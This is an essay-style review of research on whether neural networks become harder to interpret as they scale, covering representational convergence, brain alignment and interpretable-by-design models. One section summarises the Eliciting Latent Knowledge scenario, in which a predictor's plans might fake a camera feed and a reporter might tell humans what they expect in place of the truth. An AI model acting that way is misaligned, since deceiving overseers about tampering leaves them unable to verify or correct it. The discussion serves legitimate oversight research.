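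Poor captions may explain some of the missing trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a recent vision model on several collections of captions. Performance on a general-knowledge test correlated with alignment at 0.46 for Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and at 0.66 for careful descriptions written by people. Cutting the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so detail mattered less than quality. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with alignment. These comparisons again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they restore the trend for broad categories but do not resolve the objection about fine distinctions.

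Richer descriptions don't seem to close the gap either. Koepke and colleagues gave language models captions of up to 500 words and found that alignment stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also compared how models order the distances between images. Two vision models from different families had an agreement score of about 0.82, where 1 is perfect, while vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement possible between vision models. Models of the same kind agreed on the fine structure, so it wasn't noise.

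Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that this difference is in the data, so scale cannot remove it. In a vision model, two photographs from their study, one of a street with red buses and the other of an old building at night, had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions had a similarity of only 0.44. Two captions about small birds had a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs scored −0.06.

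They also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", averaging photographs to represent each concept. Every text model ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence against identical representations but weaker evidence against shared concepts, because a photograph of Paris doesn't show that it is a capital, and a person who had only seen photographs would fail the same test.

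The disagreement is partly about what should count as convergence. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), four studies applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions. Agreement on broad categories, which matters for a person trying to read a network, holds up in all of the re-tests described here. But the dispute about alien concepts is mostly about fine distinctions, like those between breeds of terrier, where the evidence for convergence between vision and language is weakest.

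### Whether models come closer to people

Similarity between networks' representations would help people more if those representations also resembled people's own. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, proposes a way to test whether they do. If scale pushes networks towards a representation of reality that brains share, larger networks should resemble brains more closely.

Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does, with similar shades close together. The earlier researchers had found that larger models matched human perception better. Beyond colour, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments, a more favourable view of the fine structure than Koepke and colleagues take.

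The most direct evidence on model size comes from recordings of the human cortex. In *Scale matters*, researchers at Princeton and other universities recorded brain activity from ten epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast story of about 5,000 words. The patients already had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, and the analysis used 160 of these in areas that respond to language. The researchers ran the transcript through 20 language models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the signal at each electrode from the model's internal activity at each word. They used nine-tenths of the story to fit the formula and the remaining tenth to test it, and repeated this until each tenth had served as the test.

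Prediction improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, up to about 7 billion. To separate the effect of size from that of training data, the researchers compared four models from one family, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. The largest predicted activity better than the smallest in four of the five brain regions examined. The improvement remained after the researchers reduced every model's activity to the same number of dimensions, so it was not simply due to larger models having more numbers to fit.

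The trend beyond 7 billion parameters is less clear. The researchers describe a plateau, but one peer reviewer thought readers might see a decline after 13 billion, and one model with 66 billion parameters did worse than smaller ones. The story may also have been too short to contain many of the rare patterns that only the largest models learn.

In larger models, the layers that best matched the brain came relatively early. The researchers suggest that the later layers specialise in predicting the next word and may diverge increasingly from how the brain processes language. So as a model grows, it could become more human-like in one part and less so in another.

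Studies of reading times point to a similar split. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its surprisal, −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. A word with a probability of ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) summarises work by Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler, who found that surprisal matched reading times better as models trained on more text, up to about 2 billion words, and then steadily worse with further training. Surprisal from models with more parameters also matched reading times less well.

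| What researchers take from the model | What they predict with it | Result with more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | Electrical activity in the cortex | Better up to about 7 billion, then flat or falling |
| Surprisal of each word | Brain scans (fMRI) | Worse |
| Surprisal of each word | Reading times | Worse |

The second row comes from *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025). It suggests that the conflict is between models' internal activity and their predictions, not between brains and behaviour. As models get larger, their internal activity matches people better, at least up to a point, while their predictions match people worse.

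Oh and Schuler's explanation is that the stronger models are too good at predicting rare words, especially nouns and adjectives. These words still surprise human readers, so the models underestimate how long people will spend on them. For example, the word "ptarmigan" in a bird guide might surprise a reader, but a model trained on thousands of bird guides would give it a fair probability. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes a second distortion that grows with models' capacity, in which larger models underestimate reading times for names and overestimate them for function words such as "of". *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) argues against another possible explanation, that the models had already seen the test passages during training.

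This rise and decline only partly resembles Olah's curve. The peak comes after very little training by current standards, long before models reach human level in most tasks. And a model that predicts "ptarmigan" knows more than most readers, but they would not struggle to learn the concept. The studies show that a system can stop predicting like a person well before its concepts become hard for people to understand.

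In vision models, the measured likeness to the brain depends heavily on which layer researchers compare. *Scale matters* found the best match in language models at intermediate layers, and *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) finds the same in vision models when people's brain activity is used to identify the picture they are looking at. Using the final layer, accuracy was 17.5 per cent for DINOv2, a strong modern vision model, and 40.3 per cent for ResNet-50, a much smaller one. Using the best layer of each model, accuracy rose consistently with size. Comparing the wrong layers can therefore make likeness to the brain appear to decline as models grow.

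The usual scores may also be too coarse to settle the matter. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a wide range of vision models with human visual cortex and found that very different models scored about the same. On one measure, the best models matched a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains did. Once models reach that level, the measure can no longer show whether a more capable model is closer to people or further away.

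### Agreement without understanding

Even perfect alignment would not make a network readable. Suppose one network represents dogs as (1, 0) and cars as (0, 1), so its first neuron responds to dogs and its second to cars. A second network has the same representation rotated by 45 degrees, with dogs at (0.71, 0.71) and cars at (−0.71, 0.71). Distances between points are the same in both networks, so the neighbours are identical and the alignment score is 1. But the second network's second neuron is polysemantic, because it responds to both dogs and cars. Likewise, a model can match people's similarity judgments without having clearer neurons.

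Two networks can also place the same photographs close together using different circuits, just as two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods. A high alignment score therefore doesn't explain why either network gave a particular answer.

The shared part may be small as well. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the alignment between language and vision models, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120. They suggest that the remaining dimensions mainly hold noise or information specific to one kind of data. But Koepke and colleagues found that much of what vision and language do not share is consistent within each kind of data. An auditor who could read only the shared part would have clear labels for it but would miss much of what the models represent.

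The convergence arguments may not apply to some of the systems that people most expect to have alien concepts. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, and note that a specialised system may find effective shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of reality. AlphaGo Zero, which only played Go, is a specialised system. Huh and colleagues also point out that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make current networks resemble people and one another even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

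For general systems, the Platonic hypothesis is compatible with the alien stretch of Olah's curve. Under this hypothesis, strong networks converge on the same representation of reality, which may include regularities that people have missed. If so, all sufficiently strong networks would learn the same concepts, which would be unfamiliar and obscure to us. Convergence would still make those concepts easier to study, because specialists could look in each new network for concepts they had found in earlier ones instead of starting again.

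## The view that networks outgrow human comprehension

Even if strong networks all arrive at the same concepts, people might still be unable to understand those networks. Several researchers expect this to happen as networks grow, but they mean different things by it. An explanation could be too long for anyone to read and remember, even though every part of it makes sense, as in a telephone directory. A concept could take more study to master than anyone has time for. Or people might be unable to form the concept however long they study, just as a dog presumably can't form the concept of a prime number.

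These failures call for different remedies. Indexes, summaries and extra readers help when an explanation is too long, while better teaching and new vocabulary help when its concepts take too much effort to learn. None of these would help with a concept that no human mind can form, and only such a concept would make the final decline in Olah's curve an absolute limit on human comprehension. Writers often treat evidence of one failure as proof of another.

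### Too long to read

The argument from complexity starts with the size of networks. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticise attempts to explain networks through individual neurons and circuits. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation that fits in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which is less than a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could replace the weights, they argue, developers would not have needed such a large model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018 about networks that spot pedestrians. He said that if simple rules could do the job, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

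A shorter explanation has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out unusual cases. Much of a network's complexity comes from handling situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in those same situations. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule in the air.

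Even when each feature is clear on its own, there can be too many for a person to read. The largest dictionary that Anthropic built for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. At one minute each, reading them would take about 570,000 hours, or some 280 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. If each feature also interacts with 100 others, there are 1.7 billion interacting pairs, and reading those at the same speed would take another 14,000 working years.

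A thousand readers could get through the features in just over 14 weeks and the pairs in 14 years. But each would have read only a thousandth of the material and someone would still have to combine their findings, so hiring more people would shorten the job without producing anyone who understands the whole network.

AI Frontiers also gives an example from 2023, when DeepMind researchers looked for the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that carried out one task. The search took months of intensive work. The parts they found performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

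The comparison with a paragraph makes the argument look stronger than it is. Olah was aiming for code roughly as long as the Linux kernel, which nobody can hold in short-term memory. Programmers work with code of that length by reading the part they need and relying on brief descriptions of the rest. A network that can't be explained in a paragraph might still be explained in a much longer text, if it were organized so that readers could find the part they need.

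People also rarely need to understand a whole network to answer a particular question. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a security system that might fool its own cameras. Someone who asks it whether a video shows what is in the room needs a truthful answer, but doesn't need to know how the tampering works or anything else about the system's internal state. This reply is convincing for questions about one situation, but weaker for questions such as whether a network would ever sabotage its operators, which people can't settle without understanding most of it.

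The usefulness of a simplified explanation depends largely on whether readers can tell when it is safe to leave something out. Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a mortgage system that considers 100 facts about an applicant but explains its decision by the one or two most important. He objects that this explanation is inaccurate because the other facts also contributed. But the omission matters only if those facts could have changed the decision. Suppose the system approves anyone who scores over 50 points, and all the facts other than income and debt can move the total by at most 9. If income and debt alone give an applicant 70 points, the other 98 facts can't change the outcome. If they give 55, the other facts can change it. The short explanation fails in close cases, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict, but readers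 can use the 9-point limit to identify those cases.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to find limits of this kind for real networks. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, they propose borrowing renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to replace fine detail with a coarser description while tracking what the lost detail could affect. As an example of moving between levels of detail, they mention that a larger sparse autoencoder may split a "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. A reader could stop at "scientist" if the differences between the three didn't matter to the question. So far this is a research programme, and they would settle for warning signs where they can't get guarantees.

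The forum post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* disputes that neural networks are to blame for the difficulty. It argues that any system able to predict text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to read at first, because people write about everything that exists and much that doesn't. The post compares critics of neural networks to an astronomer in 1600 who dismisses Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations as inscrutable, shortly before Johannes Kepler uses them to discover his laws of planetary motion. But Kepler could condense the tables because planets follow a few simple laws. If a language model is complicated because the world is, much of its content may have no comparable summary. The post therefore does little to answer the objection that networks contain too much for a person to take in, though it is a good answer to the view that they are mysterious.

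### Too costly to learn

In the rest of their report, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center worry mainly about the resources required. They imagine a security system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system contains a predictor, which takes a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show. People approve the plans whose predicted videos look good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. The predictor must represent the interference in some way to predict the video correctly.

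The researchers therefore want to train another component, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. One, a direct translator, finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

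| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates the two reporters, and people can't supply the right answer for it if the fake is good enough.

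One remedy is to teach people more, so that they can judge harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that honest AI assistants could speed up science and explain the results. They still expect a problem, because training adjusts a network towards whatever predicts well, while scientists add ideas that they understand. There is no reason why both should reach the same knowledge for the same effort. They give the example of a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which might cost far more to train if it also had to break down and explain why a protein folds as it does than if it only predicted the shape. Given enough time and money, people could then learn anything the predictor had learned, but still never catch up with it.

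A mismatch of ontologies adds to the difficulty. An ontology here is the set of things a person or system uses to describe the world. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might represent what is at every point in space. That translation is easy, since the reporter can search the points for the diamond and then check which description fits. It gets harder if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, or if it predicts society from principles that never refer to what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's variables have no tidy relation to human ones. They thought in 2021 that language models might already do some of their processing in such ways, and might become less comprehensible as they reached and surpassed human abilities.

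The predictor's size can change which reporter training favours. Developers could penalise complicated reporters, hoping to rule out the human simulator, which has to include a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size however large the predictor gets, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes 100 pages to specify, while the translator takes 20 pages for a small predictor and 500 for a large one. The same penalty would then favour the translator in the small system and the simulator in the large one. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it sets no limit on the translation's length.

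This is a worst-case argument, not a measurement. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable case that would defeat a training method, and they model the predictor as a tidy network of probabilities, though they don't expect real systems to work that way. They also suggest that people who had the predictor's whole model in front of them might recognise the right translation within a few years, much sooner than they could have discovered the model themselves. Their concern is that developers wouldn't wait that long, not that humans would be incapable of the task.

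New words might make networks easier to understand. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, and that people should coin words for the machine concepts they lack. A long description could also identify such a concept, but repeating it would be awkward, and people could not combine it with other words as they do with "house" in "houseboat". A new word also discourages researchers from assuming that a network's concept of "sentiment" is the same as their own.

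Hewitt and colleagues recognise that naming a concept is different from understanding it. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they say a new word succeeds when the concept lies just beyond what the learner can manage alone. This is why experts make the best first students, as chess grandmasters did for concepts from AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what only machines can do. This would give people more to learn, but each new concept wouldn't necessarily be harder to learn than the last.

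Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, each training example paired a request containing the word with a one-sentence answer, and the model learned to give such answers when the word appeared in a request. When the researchers asked it for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack", which made no sense to them. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

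They also compared new words with the model's own explanations of them for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. They measured how far each moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. On average, the new words covered 92 per cent of the distance, the model's longer descriptions 83 per cent, and its first synonyms 25 per cent. The descriptions were much less reliable for some concepts than for others. For the habit of using the word "like" a lot, the new word covered the full distance, but the description only 32 per cent.

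Using "lack" to mean "brief" is alien, but anyone can learn it in a moment once told, so an unfamiliar concept need not be difficult. However, the researchers chose the seven concepts themselves, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model could explain a concept that people don't have. A word for such a concept might let people use the concept before they understood it, much as a patient can ask for a medicine by name without knowing how it works.

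### Impossible to grasp

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of that property. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people can't form a concept of that property. Since closure depends on the type of mind, a network might have concepts that people can't form.

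McGinn's claim is difficult to test. According to *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (Arias Domínguez, 2019), McGinn acknowledges that the claim expresses an intuition, so critics have no premises to attack. But this also gives people who don't share the intuition little reason to accept it.

A more specific objection is that McGinn conflates two kinds of limit. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes being unable to represent a true theory from being unable to find it intelligible. For example, physicists can write down quantum mechanics and make excellent predictions with it even if it never feels natural to them. *An Evaluation of McGinn's Thesis of Cognitive Closure* defends McGinn by arguing that a person must grasp a theory as well as represent it.

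This defence is strong for neural networks. Anyone with access to a network's weights already has a complete and exact representation of it. As Yampolskiy notes, they could even convert the network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. If a correct representation were enough for understanding, no such network could be beyond human comprehension, and interpretability research would be unnecessary.

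Yampolskiy tries to prove that people will be unable to understand some decisions made by advanced AI. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no person can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. These are demanding standards. People learn a great deal from explanations in medicine and economics, though few of those are 100 per cent accurate.

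In one argument, he compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are 2ᴺ possible files of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every file. But the files that resist compression are mostly random, and a trained network isn't random, because it predicts well only by picking up regularities in its data. The argument shows that some conceivable decisions have no shorter explanation, but not that a real network makes any of them. Even if one did, the explanation would be too long, which is different from being impossible to understand.

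Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, under which some true mathematical statements cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. He reasons that if decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about. Another problem is that a network reaches each decision by a finite calculation. Writing out every multiplication and addition would prove that the network gives this output for this input, although the proof might run to billions of lines.

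Another argument concerns differences in ability. Yampolskiy predicts that people can't understand any concept that requires an IQ above about 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how difficult a concept is. Yampolskiy also doesn't identify a concept that requires such a score.

Yampolskiy also compares people to the simplest machines in computer science, which can't recognise some patterns that more powerful machines can. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether brackets match once they are nested too deeply, because it has too few states to track the depth. People would lose count too, but they could keep a tally on paper. He concedes that people fall short of superintelligent machines in practice but would match them given infinite time. Most of his case is therefore about length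 and cost. Those limits may still be severe, but money, tools and time can extend them.

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, takes the opposite view. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain can run any program a computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people can extend both with technology. He also responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that specialised brains might let extraterrestrials understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that specialised hardware is still a kind of computer, so engineers could build a device that sent the same signals and connect it to a person's brain, and that person could then think the missing thoughts.

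Patel doubts that people can expand the speed and memory of their brains so easily. He also notes that more than a fifth of American adults fall into the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says that they could, unless they had brain damage, but that they would have to want to and might first have to learn much of a culture. This answer makes his claim almost as hard to test as McGinn's, because he can blame any failure to learn on a lack of interest or background.

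A forum discussion, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, raises a more basic objection, that running a program isn't the same as understanding it. One participant says that with infinite time and an infinite notebook, they could probably compute a given value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, but still couldn't say anything meaningful about the result. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A participant answers that the understanding would then belong to the person and the pencil together, unless the important points ended up in the person's head. The same participant accepts that someone whose brain was gradually extended might come to understand anything, but not that they could explain it to their earlier self.

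McGinn and Deutsch are therefore partly answering different questions. McGinn asks what the human mind can grasp as it is, while Deutsch asks what a person could grasp with unlimited additions to their brain. Someone auditing a network today has software tools but an ordinary brain, so Deutsch's argument is little practical help to them even if it is correct. An overseer with AI assistants would be better equipped, but might get conclusions they could use but not understand.

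Another participant in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* points out that people can't know they are universal explainers, since they couldn't think of the concepts they were missing. If a feature improved a network's predictions for years and no expert could learn to recognise when it would be active, people would have good reason to think they lacked a concept. But they still couldn't tell whether the concept was beyond human comprehension or just needed another decade of study, because no amount of failure can rule out that someone will eventually learn it.

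### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes establish that a result is right without understanding why. Yampolskiy describes the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it was correct, as when a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies to each of the first 11 moves, there are 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines of play. A computer can check them all, and a player can accept the result, without anyone understanding why the sacrifice works.

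Mathematicians faced this situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. The strategy of the proof is fairly easy to follow. If any maps needed a fifth colour, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each arrangement could be replaced by something smaller, so that any four-colouring of the reduced map would give one for the original. The reduced map is smaller than the smallest exception, so it has a four-colouring, and therefore the exception has one too. But a computer needed more than 1,000 hours to check the arrangements, and nobody could go through its work by hand.

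The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem was a new kind of proof, because no mathematician could survey it, meaning read it through and be convinced by every step. He thought accepting it meant relying on something like experimental evidence. Defenders could reply that people also make mistakes in long handwritten proofs, and that a computer is less likely to do so. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules. Mathematicians then had to trust a small checking program and the statement of the theorem instead of the original computer code.

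Gonthier's work made the theorem more certain without making the reason for it any clearer. Only the proof's length makes it hard to understand, since a mathematics student could learn every concept it uses. A proof assistant should work just as well on a proof that depends on a concept nobody can grasp, because it checks only whether each step follows the rules.

Checking a network this way would require an exact statement of what to prove. Mathematicians can define a four-colouring in one line. To prove that the vault's predictor never approves a plan that loses the diamond, someone would first have to define "the diamond" in terms of the predictor's own variables, and Christiano and colleagues don't know how to obtain that translation.

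## The view that training and design decide, not size

Some researchers argue that networks are hard to read mainly because ordinary training doesn't reward readability. It rewards a language model only for predicting text, and superposition often helps with that. On this view, networks stay opaque as they grow because developers keep the same objective and design. If developers trained a network to use human terms from the start, they might not have to translate its variables into those terms later.

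Experiments with redesigned language models do show large effects of design. But size matters in them too, and not always in the same direction.

### Neurons that suppress their neighbours

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt from Anthropic, changed one step of the transformer so that strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. For example, activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength, while a feature with a neuron to itself, (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly all of it. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 600 neurons, without knowing which design it came from, and judged whether one idea explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

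In ordinary models, about 35 per cent of neurons passed, and this share changed little between models with one layer and those with 64. The new design raised it to about 60 per cent in models of up to 40 layers, but only to 42 per cent in the largest, which had 50 billion parameters. With 60 neurons per model, the remaining gap of nine points could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the largest model's neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

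The new step also made models perform as if they were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. An extra rescaling step restored the lost performance, but probably by amplifying weak activity and so allowing superposition again. The researchers later lost confidence in their test too, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

### Removing most of the connections

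In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, which removes most of the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron that could read from 2,000 inputs in an ordinary model then reads from only a handful, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

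To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still meet a fixed standard when every other component was frozen at its average activity. They counted the nonzero weights connecting the components in each circuit. Their overall score is the geometric mean of these counts across tasks, so one huge circuit can't dominate it. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections have a geometric mean of 100, while their arithmetic mean is 505.

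The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head (a part that copies information between positions in the text) carries the type of quotation mark forward to the end of the string. When the researchers disabled only the components in a circuit, the model did badly at the task.

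The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model mistake a nested list for a flat one. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar capability. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers had not used this behaviour to find the explanation.

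Gao and colleagues found that keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of a given size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both its predictions and its interpretability improved. Widening leaves each neuron with fewer connections. For example, a million nonzero weights give each neuron 100 connections if spread over 10,000 neurons, but only 20 if spread over 50,000. More total parameters can therefore make a model easier to interpret if most of them are zero. Increasing the number of nonzero weights is harder, and the researchers could not get past tens of millions while keeping the circuits readable.

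More training data improved the models' predictions but did not help interpretability either, since it generally made the circuits larger. Hilton and colleagues had found that more varied game levels made features clearer. Both results can be right, because they changed the diversity of the training examples and judged features rather than circuits.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights in OpenAI's design have their own explanations. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did, far more than in ordinary models. The test included a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories as well as one of the coding models, so the advantage extends beyond OpenAI's 20 tasks.

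Each circuit still takes a lot of work to understand. The researchers worked out only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some concepts were still spread across several components, especially in the harder tasks.

### Training a model to use labelled concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, has made the most direct case that opacity comes from training. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders and similar tools look for structure that nothing in training put there. The company therefore gave its models a fixed vocabulary of human concepts before training began.

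To build the vocabulary, they divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one. They grouped about 14 million different tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left a library of 33,732 concepts. A second model then labelled all the training text, about 11 billion passages.

They also inserted a concept module between the last layer of the transformer and the step that scores possible words. The module splits the model's internal activity h at each position into three parts:

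h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for the known (labelled) concepts, and u is a weighted sum of the directions for about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual r is h − k − u.

Training rewards the model for predicting text, detecting the labelled concepts, rebuilding the rest of h from discovered concepts, and keeping the known and discovered parts from carrying the same information. It also randomly deletes some of the residual so that the model learns to rely on it less.

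The model scores a possible word by multiplying h, coordinate by coordinate, by a stored list of numbers w for that word and adding the results. This step is linear, so the score splits in the same way:

h·w = k·w + u·w + r·w

For example, the word "chain" might score 5 in a text about mending a bicycle, with 3 points from known concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the residual. The 3 points might divide further into 2.2 for "bicycle repair" and 0.8 for "instructions". The parts always add up exactly to the score.

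### Fitting interpretability to size and data

The researchers trained two families of models with this module, using amounts of computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. One family writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while the other, called diffusion models, fills in masked tokens within a block. They measured four properties:

- **Concept loss** is the error in detecting which labelled concepts a passage contains.
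- **Independence loss** measures how far the known and discovered parts carry overlapping information.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a word's score that comes from known and discovered concepts together, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- **Known concept alignment** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept promotes match its label.

All four improved with computation in both families. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents this as a reversal of the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. The simpler of its two formulas predicts a measure m from the computation C spent on training:

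m = e ± A·C^(−β)

As computation grows, the measure approaches the constant e, while A and β determine how far from e it starts and how fast it approaches it. The formula accounts for 49 to 75 per cent of the variation among models, depending on the measure and model family.

Computation is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a large model trained briefly can cost as much as a small one trained for a long time. The second formula therefore treats parameters P and tokens D separately:

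m = e ± (A·P^(−α) + B·D^(−β))

The fit accounts for 62 to 94 per cent of the variation. Part of this improvement may come from its two extra adjustable constants, since each family had at most 24 models. On this fit, concept detection and the separation of known from discovered concepts depend mainly on the number of parameters, while alignment with the labels depends mainly on data. No single way of dividing a computing budget is best for all four measures.

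Madsen and colleagues then compared both formulas with Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
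| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The company's report that independence loss turned out better than predicted is true only for the formula based on computation alone. The formula that fits the small models more closely predicted 0.62, and the actual loss was two and a half times as high. The loss had risen sharply in the last third of the main training run, and the researchers changed the training recipe to bring it down. Steerling-8B therefore differs from the small models in more than size, which makes it a less reliable test of either formula.

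### What the four measures leave out

These results come from the company that builds the models and concern an interface the models were trained to provide. Training directly targets three of the four measures, so it is not surprising that more training computation improves them. The fourth, alignment with the labels, is better evidence because no training objective connected a concept's direction to the words that express it.

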